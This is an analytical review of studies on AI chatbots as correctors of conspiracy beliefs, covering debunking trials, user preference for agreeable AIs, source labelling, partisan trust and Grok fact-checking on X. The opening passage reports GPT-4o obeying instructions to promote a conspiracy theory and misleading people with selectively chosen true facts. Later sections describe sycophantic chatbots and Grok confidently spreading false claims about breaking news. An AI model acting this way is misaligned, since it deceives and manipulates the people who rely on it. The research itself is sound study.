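GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had almost always complied, so whether a model resists such instructions depends on how its developer builds it, and general ability doesn't guarantee that it will.

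Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it less effective at promoting the conspiracy theory in two ways. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model promoted the theory but had about 64 percent of its usual effect. About 6 percent of its claims were false, compared with 23 percent without the instruction, so it must have persuaded people largely with true facts selected to mislead, which checking its claims one by one would not have exposed.

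In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes. Part of the gap probably comes from the limits of the scale. Participants started at 55 on average, so there were presumably more people above 60, who could not rise by 40 points, than below 40, who could not fall by 40.

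The conversation that corrected the AI's false claims left belief 5.8 points below its starting level in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second. The correction came right after the AI had promoted those claims, so these results don't show how a correction would affect someone who had believed the AI for a month.

The fourth experiment also tested whether the conversations changed what people would say in public. Before and after talking with the AI, participants drafted a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share of participants who would probably publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would probably publish one against it rose by 22. The effect was much smaller when Claude or Grok argued for the theory. The share who would publish a supporting post then rose by about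 9 points, just short of statistical significance. Debunking made people less willing to spread the theory even when it hadn't lowered their belief.

This is some of the only evidence on whether a correction changes how people act around others. For ethical reasons, the researchers never published the posts, and they asked participants to imagine an ordinary public platform. Most people don't want to look foolish there, which may be why promotion had so little effect. In a group devoted to the theory, people risk embarrassment by posting against it, so the same caution could discourage them from doing so.

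### Whether people choose an AI that agrees with them

Participants liked the AI better when it argued for the theory. In the first experiment, they scored it at 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard, compared with 5.14 when it argued against the theory. They also thought its arguments were stronger and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI in general rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after debunking. The second experiment had similar results, although the difference in trust was no longer quite significant. (One sentence in the article reports the reverse for all four experiments combined, which is hard to reconcile with its abstract and the separate results.)

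If people prefer the AI that agrees with them, being able to choose between assistants may undo what a debunking trial achieves. Someone at home who dislikes an answer can ask another chatbot. This is an inference, because participants in these experiments were undecided and talked only with the AI the researchers had assigned. No trial appears to have let conspiracy believers choose between a debunking AI and an agreeable one and then measured their belief.

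Studies on other subjects make the inference plausible. In the last of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal matter with three unlabelled AIs: one agreeable, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

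*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated an agreeable AI's answers 9 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also found, in three experiments with 3,285 participants, that people preferred chatbots that validated their views on political topics.

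As a rough calculation, suppose 55 percent of undecided people choose an AI that raises their belief in a theory by 12 points, and the rest choose one that lowers it by 13. Average belief would rise by less than a point, even though both AIs are very persuasive. Committed believers' belief would have less room to rise, but more of them would presumably choose the AI that agrees with them.

Some evidence suggests that people don't simply want agreement. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on political topics. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, by one of the researchers, reports that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the opposite, but both liked neutral answers most. The researcher suspects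 that people's considered judgement differs from what they enjoy in the moment. Unlike with tax policy, however, an AI can't be neutral about whether anyone landed on the moon and still be accurate.

People also sort themselves by politics when they choose between real assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. In 71 percent of cases, participants returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice.

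Such choices could eventually change the assistants, because companies use feedback from users to train them. Törnberg and colleagues took pairs of identical models and trained one on simulated feedback from an audience that was 90 percent Democratic and the other on feedback from one that was 90 percent Republican. Depending on the model, the pairs then disagreed on 12 to 41 percent of new questions that divide the two parties. In a smaller test, the gap almost disappeared when both models learned from the whole population. The audiences were deliberately extreme, so the experiment shows that models can drift apart this way but doesn't estimate how far they already have. An assistant with many conspiracy believers among its users might drift towards their theories by the same process.

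Choosing an AI that shares one's politics is much less harmful if the AI is accurate. In the second experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 Americans chose between two fact-checking chatbots after seeing examples of the left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets each one used. Most liberals (88.8 percent) and conservatives (64.2 percent) picked the bot that matched their politics. Yet when a bot correctly told people that a headline was false, their trust in the headline fell by an average of 0.85 points on a five-point scale, about the same as the 0.78 points in the first experiment, where everyone had to use both bots.

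The researchers designed both bots to consult fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, and each was right about false headlines at least 85 percent of the time. When a bot wrongly called a false headline true, people trusted the headline more. The trial used news headlines rather than theories that participants had believed for years, but the result suggests that believers could choose the assistant they like and still receive corrections, as long as every popular assistant is accurate. Developers have built some chatbots to support conspiracy theories, and a believer who chooses one may never see a correction.

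## Trials that change who the AI corrector appears to be

People who believe in a cover-up usually distrust the institutions they think are behind it, and often the journalists and fact-checkers who deny it. They might see an AI as neutral, since a program has no career or reputation to protect. Psychologists call the assumption that machines are objective the machine heuristic, and it could lead believers to accept corrections from an AI that they would reject from a newspaper. But large companies build these programs, so believers could just as easily see ChatGPT as another institution with something to hide.

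Researchers can test whether the apparent source of a correction matters by keeping the correction the same and changing who seems to give it. Most of these trials recruited ordinary Americans and sorted them by party or by trust in the media, and neither identifies conspiracy believers. Most Republicans belong to no conspiracy community. In the trials on the Trump shooting and the Kirk killing, believers came from both parties, and the AI persuaded both groups about equally. Results for Republicans are therefore only weak evidence of how a conspiracy community would respond.

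### The same conversation with an AI or a person

A few trials recruited people for their false beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people, of whom 506 had named a conspiracy theory and the rest had named another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. After two rounds, belief in the conspiracy theories had fallen by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither what participants were told nor a more human writing style made a significant difference.

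In their comments at the end, 45 percent of the expert group clearly thought the expert was a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The trial was still large enough to detect a big difference. Its estimate of the gap between the two types of belief has a margin of about 2.4 points either way, and the margin for the label should be similar. If a human label added 6 points to the effect and a third of the expert group didn't believe it, a gap of about 4 points would remain, which is larger than that margin.

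*Artificial Influence?*, a 2025 study of 1,690 Americans with at least one false or unsupported belief, used a similar method. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, the researchers presented ChatGPT as itself, as a human expert or as a layperson. People became less certain of their beliefs in all three cases, so looking like an AI gave it no special credibility. Two beliefs common among Republicans, about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, were exceptions to this fall in certainty. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found that labels made no significant difference to how persuasive short messages about policy proposals were.

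A trial on COVID-19 conspiracy theories had a different result. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American adults with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, and analysed data from 554 who described a conspiracy theory they believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with about two-thirds of them. The researchers introduced it to some as an AI and to others as a person (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker), and had it write in the same human-like style for both. Belief fell by 7.9 points more with the AI label, and 13.8 points more with the human label, than in a control group that chatted about the fire department.

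Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed person and more threatening to their self-image and their freedom to make up their own minds.

The result deserves attention because these participants are closer to a conspiracy community than any sample sorted by party. But the 6-point gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, because they doubted they were talking to a human. People that suspicious may also be harder to persuade. If none of the 87 changed their minds, including them would cut the gap to less than 2 points. If they responded like the AI-label group, the gap would be about 4 points.

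Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from the earlier one. People may care more about who is advising them when the subject is their health, and the public may have become warier of chatbots. The study recruited only people who had used a chatbot before, so it left out anyone who avoids AI altogether.

None of these trials found that believers were more persuaded by a correction because it came from an AI. A person who could produce the same facts as quickly would apparently do at least as well. But labeling a chatbot as human would be dishonest, so the more useful comparison is between a conversation with an acknowledged AI and no conversation. The acknowledged AI still reduced belief among people who were hostile to the vaccine and doubted the AI's neutrality.

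### Fact-check labels and political party

The case for AI as a neutral party comes mostly from experiments with warning labels on social media posts. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed eight posts, half of them false, to 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter in May 2023. The false posts carried either no warning or one from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. The AI tool's warnings reduced trust in false posts slightly more than the others did. This advantage was clear among people who distrusted news organisations but absent among those who trusted them. Political leaning made no significant difference.

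This suggests that some people who reject the media will listen to an AI. However, distrust of the media was normal in this sample, where the median score was −1 on a scale from −6 (strongest distrust) to 6 (strongest trust). Many people in the distrustful group may have thought only that the news was biased, not that journalists were hiding a murder.

*AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, published by the University of Colorado's Leeds School of Business in April 2026, describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. The experiments used true and false posts on subjects such as vaccines and immigration. Fact-checks attributed to an AI reduced belief in false news more than those attributed to humans, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both and gave more weight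 to the reputation of the news source.

Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, suggests that conservatives trust humans because they find them predictable, while progressives may trust the technology. But if conservatives reacted equally to both kinds of fact-check, their reactions don't show that they trust humans more.

Republicans responded slightly better to AI labels than to fact-checkers' labels in a September 2025 experiment by Hegemann, reported in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*. In a simulated Facebook feed, 1,450 Republicans saw 12 posts endorsing misleading statements by Donald Trump and five endorsing true ones. The misleading posts had either no label or a label from fact-checkers, other users (as in Community Notes) or AI. Participants liked, shared or commented on 57.5 percent of the misleading posts when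 they had no label, 56.5 percent when the label came from fact-checkers, 55.4 percent when it came from other users and 55.2 percent when it came from AI. These percentages leave out 241 people who engaged with nothing, but including them gives a similar pattern.

The AI label's advantage over fact-checkers, about 1.3 points, held up under several checks, but its advantage over other users was small enough to be due to chance. Hegemann (2025) suggests in a separate article, *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, that Republicans may see AI as less biased, but the experiment didn't measure that. The AI label also prevented only about one engagement in 25, and a comment counted as engagement even if it agreed with the label.

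The Colorado and London results conflict less than they appear to. An experiment with 370 people was too small to detect a 1.3-point difference among its conservatives. Hegemann recruited no Democrats, so AI labels might have worked even better on them.

People can also be influenced by a corrector they don't trust. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans led by Cameron Martel, a marketing professor at Johns Hopkins University. Labels from fact-checkers reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 25 percent overall, and by more than 16 percent among people with little trust in fact-checkers. Glauser notes that much less is known about how the public views AI fact-checking, but Martel's result suggests that even good polling on trust would be a poor guide to whether AI corrections work.

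### When the AI seems to take sides

Labels that mention only "AI" don't indicate its political leaning. When He and colleagues let participants choose a chatbot, most picked the one that shared their politics. The researchers also ran an experiment without that choice, in which 412 Americans checked eight political headlines, four with each of two chatbots. Both ran on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as Mother Jones and presented a left-leaning viewpoint, and the other searched right-leaning outlets such as Breitbart and presented a right-leaning viewpoint. Most participants correctly identified each bot's leaning.

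The researchers measured political mismatch as the distance between a participant's own politics and where they placed the bot, both on a seven-point scale. For example, a slightly liberal person who thought the bot was moderate was one point away. When the bot correctly called a headline false, this distance had no detectable effect on how far trust in the headline fell. The same was true in their second experiment, which brought the total to 705 people, although few people in that experiment had chosen a bot they disagreed with.

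A bot from the other political side was slightly less able to convince people of true headlines that clashed with their politics. This resembles the Trump shooting trial, where the AI weakened belief in a plot without raising trust in the official explanation. AI may be better at making people doubt a claim than at making them accept an account they distrust.

An explicit warning about bias reduces an AI's persuasiveness more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The stronger version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with Donald Trump for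 Democrats and with Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the stronger warning, which reduced the effect by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40 percent). Among people who had strongly agreed with the belief, 34.4 percent reversed their view without a warning and 22.1 percent with the stronger one. The difference between the parties was not significant.

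The warning led people to write longer messages and push back harder, with little sign that they stopped paying attention. This is reassuring for a single conversation, because someone who argues gives the AI objections to answer. But they were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, so later corrections could reach fewer of them.

Members of a conspiracy community would probably hear such warnings often, and from people they trust more than a survey, so a loss of 28 percent after one warning may understate the problem. The beliefs in question were also common economic mistakes (93 percent of the people surveyed held at least one), and presumably few participants had friendships that depended on them.

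Outside the laboratory, people often know which AI is correcting them. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) analyzed the requests people make to two assistants on X: Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, and Perplexity, an AI search service. They also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from the assistants made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which assistant had written a fact-check, responses split by party for Grok but not for Perplexity.

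The likely reason is that people associate Grok with Musk's politics, while few associate Perplexity with a party. If so, an owner's reputation can make a named assistant seem partisan, whatever it writes. But the result concerns Democrats and Republicans, not conspiracy believers. A conspiracy believer might like Grok because Musk attacks the mainstream media, or distrust it because a billionaire owns it, and party membership doesn't determine which.

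### Why the results differ

The studies that sort people by party or by attitude differ in at least four ways that could affect their results.

| Study | Data from | Form of correction | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds School of Business | 2020 and 2022 news cycles | Fact-check attributed to an unnamed AI | Belief and intention to share |
| Horne | May 2023 | Warning from an unnamed AI | Trust and intention to share |
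| Hegemann | September 2025 | Label from an unnamed AI | Likes, shares and comments |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | December 2025 to January 2026 | Conversation with ChatGPT | Agreement with a mistaken belief |
| Renault and colleagues | 2025 or early 2026 | Fact-check by Grok or Perplexity | Accuracy of beliefs |
| He and colleagues | Late 2025 or later | Conversation with a left- or right-leaning chatbot | Trust in headlines |

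The public's idea of AI has changed, so results from 2020 or even 2023 may not describe how people see it now. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most people had never talked with anything like it. Hegemann cites a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false news, the reverse of the 2025 result. Familiarity with chatbots could explain some of that change, but AI has also become a political subject. Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI", and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people from both parties thought chatbots leaned left.

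A label with no explanation gives people little to judge except its source. An AI that explains its answer also gives them evidence, which may be why political distance mattered so little to He and colleagues' participants. Evidence can't be the only reason, because Ballot and colleagues found a difference between the AI and human labels after three rounds of argument.

Belief, trust and engagement can change independently. In Horne's experiment, trust in a post and willingness to share it were only weakly correlated (0.3). A label may make people embarrassed to share something they still believe. Hegemann's result is therefore evidence about behaviour, but only weak evidence of whether anyone believed Trump's statements less.

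Naming the AI probably matters most for predicting how people will respond outside the trials. People can imagine an unnamed AI as a neutral machine, but a believer who asks an assistant a question knows whose product it is. The label experiments may therefore overstate how neutral AI will seem to people in everyday use.

### When the AI is wrong or unsure

If people accept corrections from an AI whose politics they dislike, they may accept its mistakes too. The best-known evidence is *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, some of them with ChatGPT 3.5's answers from early 2023. ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true ones, it labeled three true and four false, and gave uncertain answers on the other 13.

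Seeing these answers didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. Belief in true headlines ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 percentage points, and belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9. The unsure answers often began with a statement that the claim was possible, which some readers may have taken as mild support. But the 9-point rise is based on only two headlines, so it could reflect something peculiar to them.

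Fact-checks written by people improved discernment (the gap between belief in true and in false headlines) by 18 points. The researchers didn't tell participants that people had written these fact-checks, and they collected these responses a year later, so the result doesn't show that participants preferred a human source. The human fact-checks gave a plain and correct verdict on every headline, and that accuracy and clarity could explain the whole difference.

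Newer models make fewer mistakes. The chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments could search the web. They caught most false headlines and judged 80 to 91 percent of true ones correctly. When they called a false headline "unverifiable", trust in the headline fell by 0.49 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.66 in the other. The 2023 answers had the opposite effect, perhaps because a clear verdict of "unverifiable" sounds more doubtful than "it is possible".

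The bots' remaining mistakes can still mislead people. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about 1 point, roughly as much as it rose when the bot correctly called one true. When a bot wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 and 0.27 points, much less than it fell when the bot correctly called one false. The bots usually gave the same verdict each time they checked a headline, so these estimates depend on a small set of headlines that were hard to check.

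People may be less critical of AI than of other fact-checkers. In *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), participants followed labels attributed to AI more often than labels from other sources, so their judgements were the most accurate when the AI label was right and the least accurate when it was wrong.

Using AI to correct conspiracy theories is riskiest just after an event. Martel told Glauser that AI can be very helpful with well-debunked conspiracy theories but struggles with breaking news. Glauser cites an Al Jazeera report that Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash. Web search helps only once someone has published reliable reporting. Until then, an AI that sounds certain could start a false belief, and believers might see a later reversal as a cover-up.

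### Chatbots that present several viewpoints

An AI might win over people who distrust the media by showing them more than one side. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints* (Dolan, 2026) describes two small experiments in which Shreya Dubey and colleagues recruited people because they held conspiracy beliefs. Participants used a chatbot called Infobot, which offered summaries of eight articles about climate change. Four gave mainstream scientific views, and four argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax.

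The first experiment compared 84 people with strong general conspiracy beliefs to 93 with weak ones. Those with strong beliefs trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. But the two groups hardly differed in whether they thought humans were warming the planet, so many of the conspiracy believers had no particular reason to object to the mainstream articles. The researchers then recruited people based on their conspiracy beliefs about climate change, 23 with strong beliefs and 35 with weak ones. Again, those with strong beliefs trusted the chatbot more.

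So conspiracy believers don't reject every AI as a hostile institution. But the experiments measured trust in the chatbot, not whether anyone's beliefs changed, and Infobot never told believers they were wrong. Dubey warns that putting fringe claims beside settled science can make the two look equally credible.

A debunking chatbot could use part of this approach by describing a believer's case fairly before arguing against it. Nobody appears to have tested whether the believer would still have the extra trust afterward. Even when offered both sides, people with strong conspiracy beliefs in the first experiment opened about as many mainstream articles as everyone else, but spent less time reading them than the alternative ones.

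## Records of people who chose to consult an AI fact-checker

Researchers in the trials gave people a chatbot, and most of them talked to it, but outside a trial people have to choose to consult one. Those who do may differ from those who don't in their politics, education or willingness to change their minds, which researchers call self-selection. Records of voluntary use are the best available evidence on whether AI assistants bring corrections to more people. They are much weaker evidence on whether people accept those corrections, because few include a measure of users' beliefs before and after.

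### Visitors to debunkbot.com

Costello and colleagues expected press coverage of their 2024 trial, so they put a public version of its chatbot at debunkbot.com. Visitors go through much the same steps as the trial's debunking group. Dollman (2025) examined roughly the first four months of visits in *Debunkbot Analysis*, using data Costello shared.

The site had more than 30,000 visitors in that time, and the vast majority left before finishing. Perhaps one in ten finished, since the scale of Dollman's weekly chart shrinks tenfold when he removes those who didn't. He thinks the others mostly came to look at the site. But many of them seem to have typed in a theory before leaving, because the ten most popular subjects account for more than 15,000 mentions. In the trials, only about 2 to 8 percent of people dropped out of a debunking dialogue.

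Of the people who stayed on the debunking site and gave their politics, 68 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 11.5 percent were Republicans or leaned Republican. Participants were 48 years old on average and 89 percent white, and more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Most had presumably read about the trial in the news. Dollman points out that people least associate this group with conspiracy theories.

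Another 34 percent of respondents refused to let the researchers use their data. Dollman regrets this because researchers would most like to study people suspicious enough to refuse, although some may simply value their privacy.

Of the participants he analysed, 61 percent became less certain of their theory, 23 percent did not change and 17 percent became more certain (the total is 101 because of rounding). The direction of the effect matches the trials, but its size is much harder to judge because everyone had the debunking dialogue, leaving no control group.

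People rarely pick exactly the same number twice on a 101-point scale, so some ratings would have fallen without any argument. If the ratings had only varied at random, the 77 percent that changed should have split roughly evenly, with 38 or 39 percent moving each way. Instead, 61 percent fell and 17 percent rose, which suggests that the AI did persuade some people. However, anyone who started at 100 could only stay there or fall, and the 61 percent includes falls of any size, from 80 to 79 as well as from 80 to 0.

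The group whose ratings didn't change is also mixed. Nine percent of participants rated their theory at 100 both times. Another 6 percent rated it at 0 both times, so they never believed it and their ratings could not fall. The 2024 trial excluded anyone who started below 50, but Dollman kept them. Three percent stayed at 50, where the slider starts, and some of them may have clicked through without answering. Without the people who stayed at 0, the share who became less certain would be 65 percent.

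Some visitors were joking. The site invites people to test their beliefs against an AI, and Dollman suspects that this wording encourages them to treat the conversation as a contest. Flat Earth came up 1,046 times, and a few visitors professed the spoof theory that birds aren't real. Jokers could bias the result in either direction. If they made up a fifth of participants and all pretended to be persuaded, 51 percent of the sincere participants became less certain. If they all pretended to be unmoved or more convinced, the figure is 76 percent.

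Dollman doesn't say whether the 61 percent includes people who, according to the site's own screening, had not described a conspiracy theory. ChatGPT judged that this was true of 44 percent of the people who wrote at least 30 characters. Two-thirds of them continued with the conspiracy version of the survey anyway. If they finished as often as everyone else, they made up about a third of its participants.

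The messages suggest limited interest even among people who had chosen to consult the AI. Most of the AI's messages were over 400 words, while most of the participants' were under 50. By the last exchange, many people wrote only "thanks", "bye" or that they weren't convinced.

DebunkBot, a free and well-publicised chatbot, attracted mainly educated Democrats, and most visitors left early. I would expect its name to put off committed believers, and these figures are consistent with that.

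### Requests for fact-checks on X

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag the AI chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies publicly. Perplexity runs a similar account. Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand give the fullest count in *@Grok Is This True?*, for which they collected English-language requests to both assistants between February and September 2025. The latest version, from September 2026, reports 1,555,275 fact-checking requests, according to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026). A February 2026 version reported 1,671,841, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two assistants. Most requests concerned politics, economics and current events.

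People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. This matches the study's survey experiment, in which responses to Grok's fact-checks split by party once people knew the fact-checks came from Grok. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both assistants rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Some Republicans must therefore have chosen to consult an assistant that then rated a post from their own side inaccurate. Fact-checking sites rarely reach people in this way. However, being a Republican doesn't make someone a conspiracy believer.

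For the latest version of the study, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. The gap was larger in the February version, which was based on 100 posts, with rates of 54.5 percent for Grok and 64.0 percent for the fact-checkers.

In the newer figures, Grok disagreed with professionals about as often as they disagreed with each other. But the professionals agreed only 59 percent of the time, so many of the posts they rated must have been vague, partly true or too recent to check. Their ratings are a poor guide to how Grok handles the moon landings, on which they would presumably all agree. Newer versions of Grok have also replaced Grok 3.

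Wack and Warren compared Grok's verdicts on requests from January and February 2026 with those of a Perplexity model, which agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. Renault and colleagues had found that the two assistants agreed on only 52.6 percent of posts, but they included uncertain verdicts, which give the assistants more ways to differ. Two AIs can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

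Demand for fact-checks seems to rise when Grok is least reliable. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, from a daily average of 1.27 million. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) lists the American strikes on Iran among the events about which Grok confidently spread false information. He advises against trusting a single answer about breaking news, though he thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts.

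### How often people ask, and who sees the answer

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) randomly sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in all languages, from 7 March to 28 May 2025. An AI model classified 17.8 percent of them as requests to verify a claim, 36.6 percent as requests for other information and 12.5 percent as part of a debate. The rest included jokes, small talk and requests for pictures.

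In the sample, 76.8 percent of users appeared only once, and Bobek and colleagues conclude that many people try Grok but few use it intensively. The sample can't really support that conclusion, because it holds only a small fraction of all exchanges. Renault and colleagues' February figures imply about 22 million interactions with the two assistants over roughly seven months. If the sample caught one exchange in 20, then 79 percent of the people who had made ten requests and appeared in the sample would appear exactly once. So the real share of one-time users is lower than 76.8 percent, perhaps much lower.

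The finding that few people see Grok's answers is better supported. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) studied 41,735 exchanges from August to November 2025 and found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days. Grok also answered only 62 percent of the posts that tagged it.

The posts that people asked about often had far larger audiences than Grok's replies. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, posts without a Community Note averaged about 957,000 impressions, though a few very popular posts inflate that average. People who wanted a claim verified tagged Grok a median of six hours after the post appeared, when many of its readers had already seen it. A popular post can draw many requests, which increases the combined audience for Grok's replies, but each reply mainly reaches the person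 who asked for it.

### Doubt, ammunition and the hope of a yes

How useful that reach is depends on why people ask. Suppose someone posts that a vaccine contains a tracking chip, and a reader asks Grok whether this is true. The reader may be unsure, may already believe the claim and hope Grok will confirm it, or may be certain it is false and want Grok to embarrass the poster. A correction could stop an unsure reader from forming a false belief and might weaken a believer's belief, but a reader who already rejects the claim doesn't need one.

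Wack and Warren's study, published in October 2026, has the most direct evidence on motives. They collected 47,899 replies that tagged Grok and used phrases such as "is this true", a 10 percent sample from two months. A version of Claude judged whether each person sincerely wanted an answer. It classed 24.4 percent of all requests as rhetorical or containing no question, but only about 14 percent of requests about posts that were still online and had started a thread. The overall figure is probably higher because Claude could no longer see some of the posts it needed to judge the requests.

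These estimates are rough because Claude had little to judge from except the post and a few words. Wack and Warren report a human check of its coding of Grok's verdicts but not of its coding of sincerity. The method also can't distinguish doubters from believers who expect a yes, since both type the same words and Claude would count both as sincere.

Party affiliation isn't enough to establish why someone asked, either. A Republican who asks about a Republican's post may doubt it or want support for it, and a Democrat who asks about the same post may be curious or want evidence against it.

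When people use Grok against each other, it is easier to detect because it shows in the surrounding conversation. Mei and colleagues read about a thousand exchanges in context and described the roles Grok played. As a "truth arbiter" it settled disputes between users, as an "advocate" it supplied one side with arguments, and as an "adversary" it took a position against the user. Fact-checking requests were more common deep in a thread, where people are more likely to be arguing. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, users who appeared more than once used Grok more for debate than other users did (18.6 percent against 10.3) and less for verification (15.0 against 20.2). Caramancion's comparison of corrections also included many people who asked Grok to correct someone else.

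There is less evidence that people consult an AI fact-checker hoping it will confirm their views. In *‘Grok, is this true?’*, Paisana, Couraceiro and colleagues (2026) read 525 replies in which people called on Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and politicians before the May 2025 election. In two of the four patterns they describe, people sought validation for an opinion or used Grok to argue on their behalf. They conclude that people used Grok mainly to gain visibility in political debate rather than to check facts. However, nearly half the replies had no clear tone or intention, and people who reply to politicians are probably more combative than most.

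Paisana and colleagues also cite an analysis by Christopher and Pepe of requests about Elon Musk's allegation that Donald Trump was involved with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier at the centre of many conspiracy theories. People mostly wanted context or a fact-check, but about 20 percent of the posts were trolling. Conspiracy communities discuss similar subjects. They also discuss subjects similar to some of those in *@GROKSET*, a collection of public conversations with Grok dominated by war, elections, vaccine safety and political scandals. But someone who asks about vaccine safety may hold any view of it.

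Nobody appears to have measured how many people hope Grok will confirm the claim they ask about. Researchers would have to ask them before Grok answers.

### What answers people get

A request for a fact-check often doesn't produce a correction. Wack and Warren's sample included 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, and it judged 51.4 percent of them true. Grok called the post false in about 41 percent of all answered requests, including those where it gave a mixed verdict or no verdict. The million and a half requests in 2025 therefore probably produced well under a million corrections.

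A "true" verdict can also be a correction, because conspiracy believers reject some true claims, such as the claim that astronauts walked on the moon. If a believer asks Grok about a NASA photograph and Grok confirms that the photograph is real, that answer contradicts the believer.

Wack and Warren point out that Community Notes can't confirm a post for ordinary readers, because X never displays notes that do so. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample.

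### After an unwelcome answer

Neither Wack and Warren nor Bobek and colleagues observed whether users accepted Grok's answers, and no study of these records appears to have followed people after an answer they disliked. There is some evidence that people can respond to such an answer by asking again.

The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a dispute over a post that compared the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Grok supported the post, and so did Perplexity when another user asked it. Perplexity's answer changed when others reworded the question. One rewording revealed a real problem with the comparison, so people who ask again aren't always trying to escape the truth. But a believer can also reword a question to get a more agreeable answer.

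A user who switched assistants would fairly often get a different verdict. Renault and colleagues found that when Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, one called it true and the other false 13.6 percent of the time. The two assistants differed less sharply in another third of cases.

Asking Grok again is less promising, because its answers can conflict. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok gave 233 posts both a true and a false verdict. At most 4,530 posts can have received more than one such verdict, so at least 5 percent of the posts with multiple verdicts got contradictory ones.

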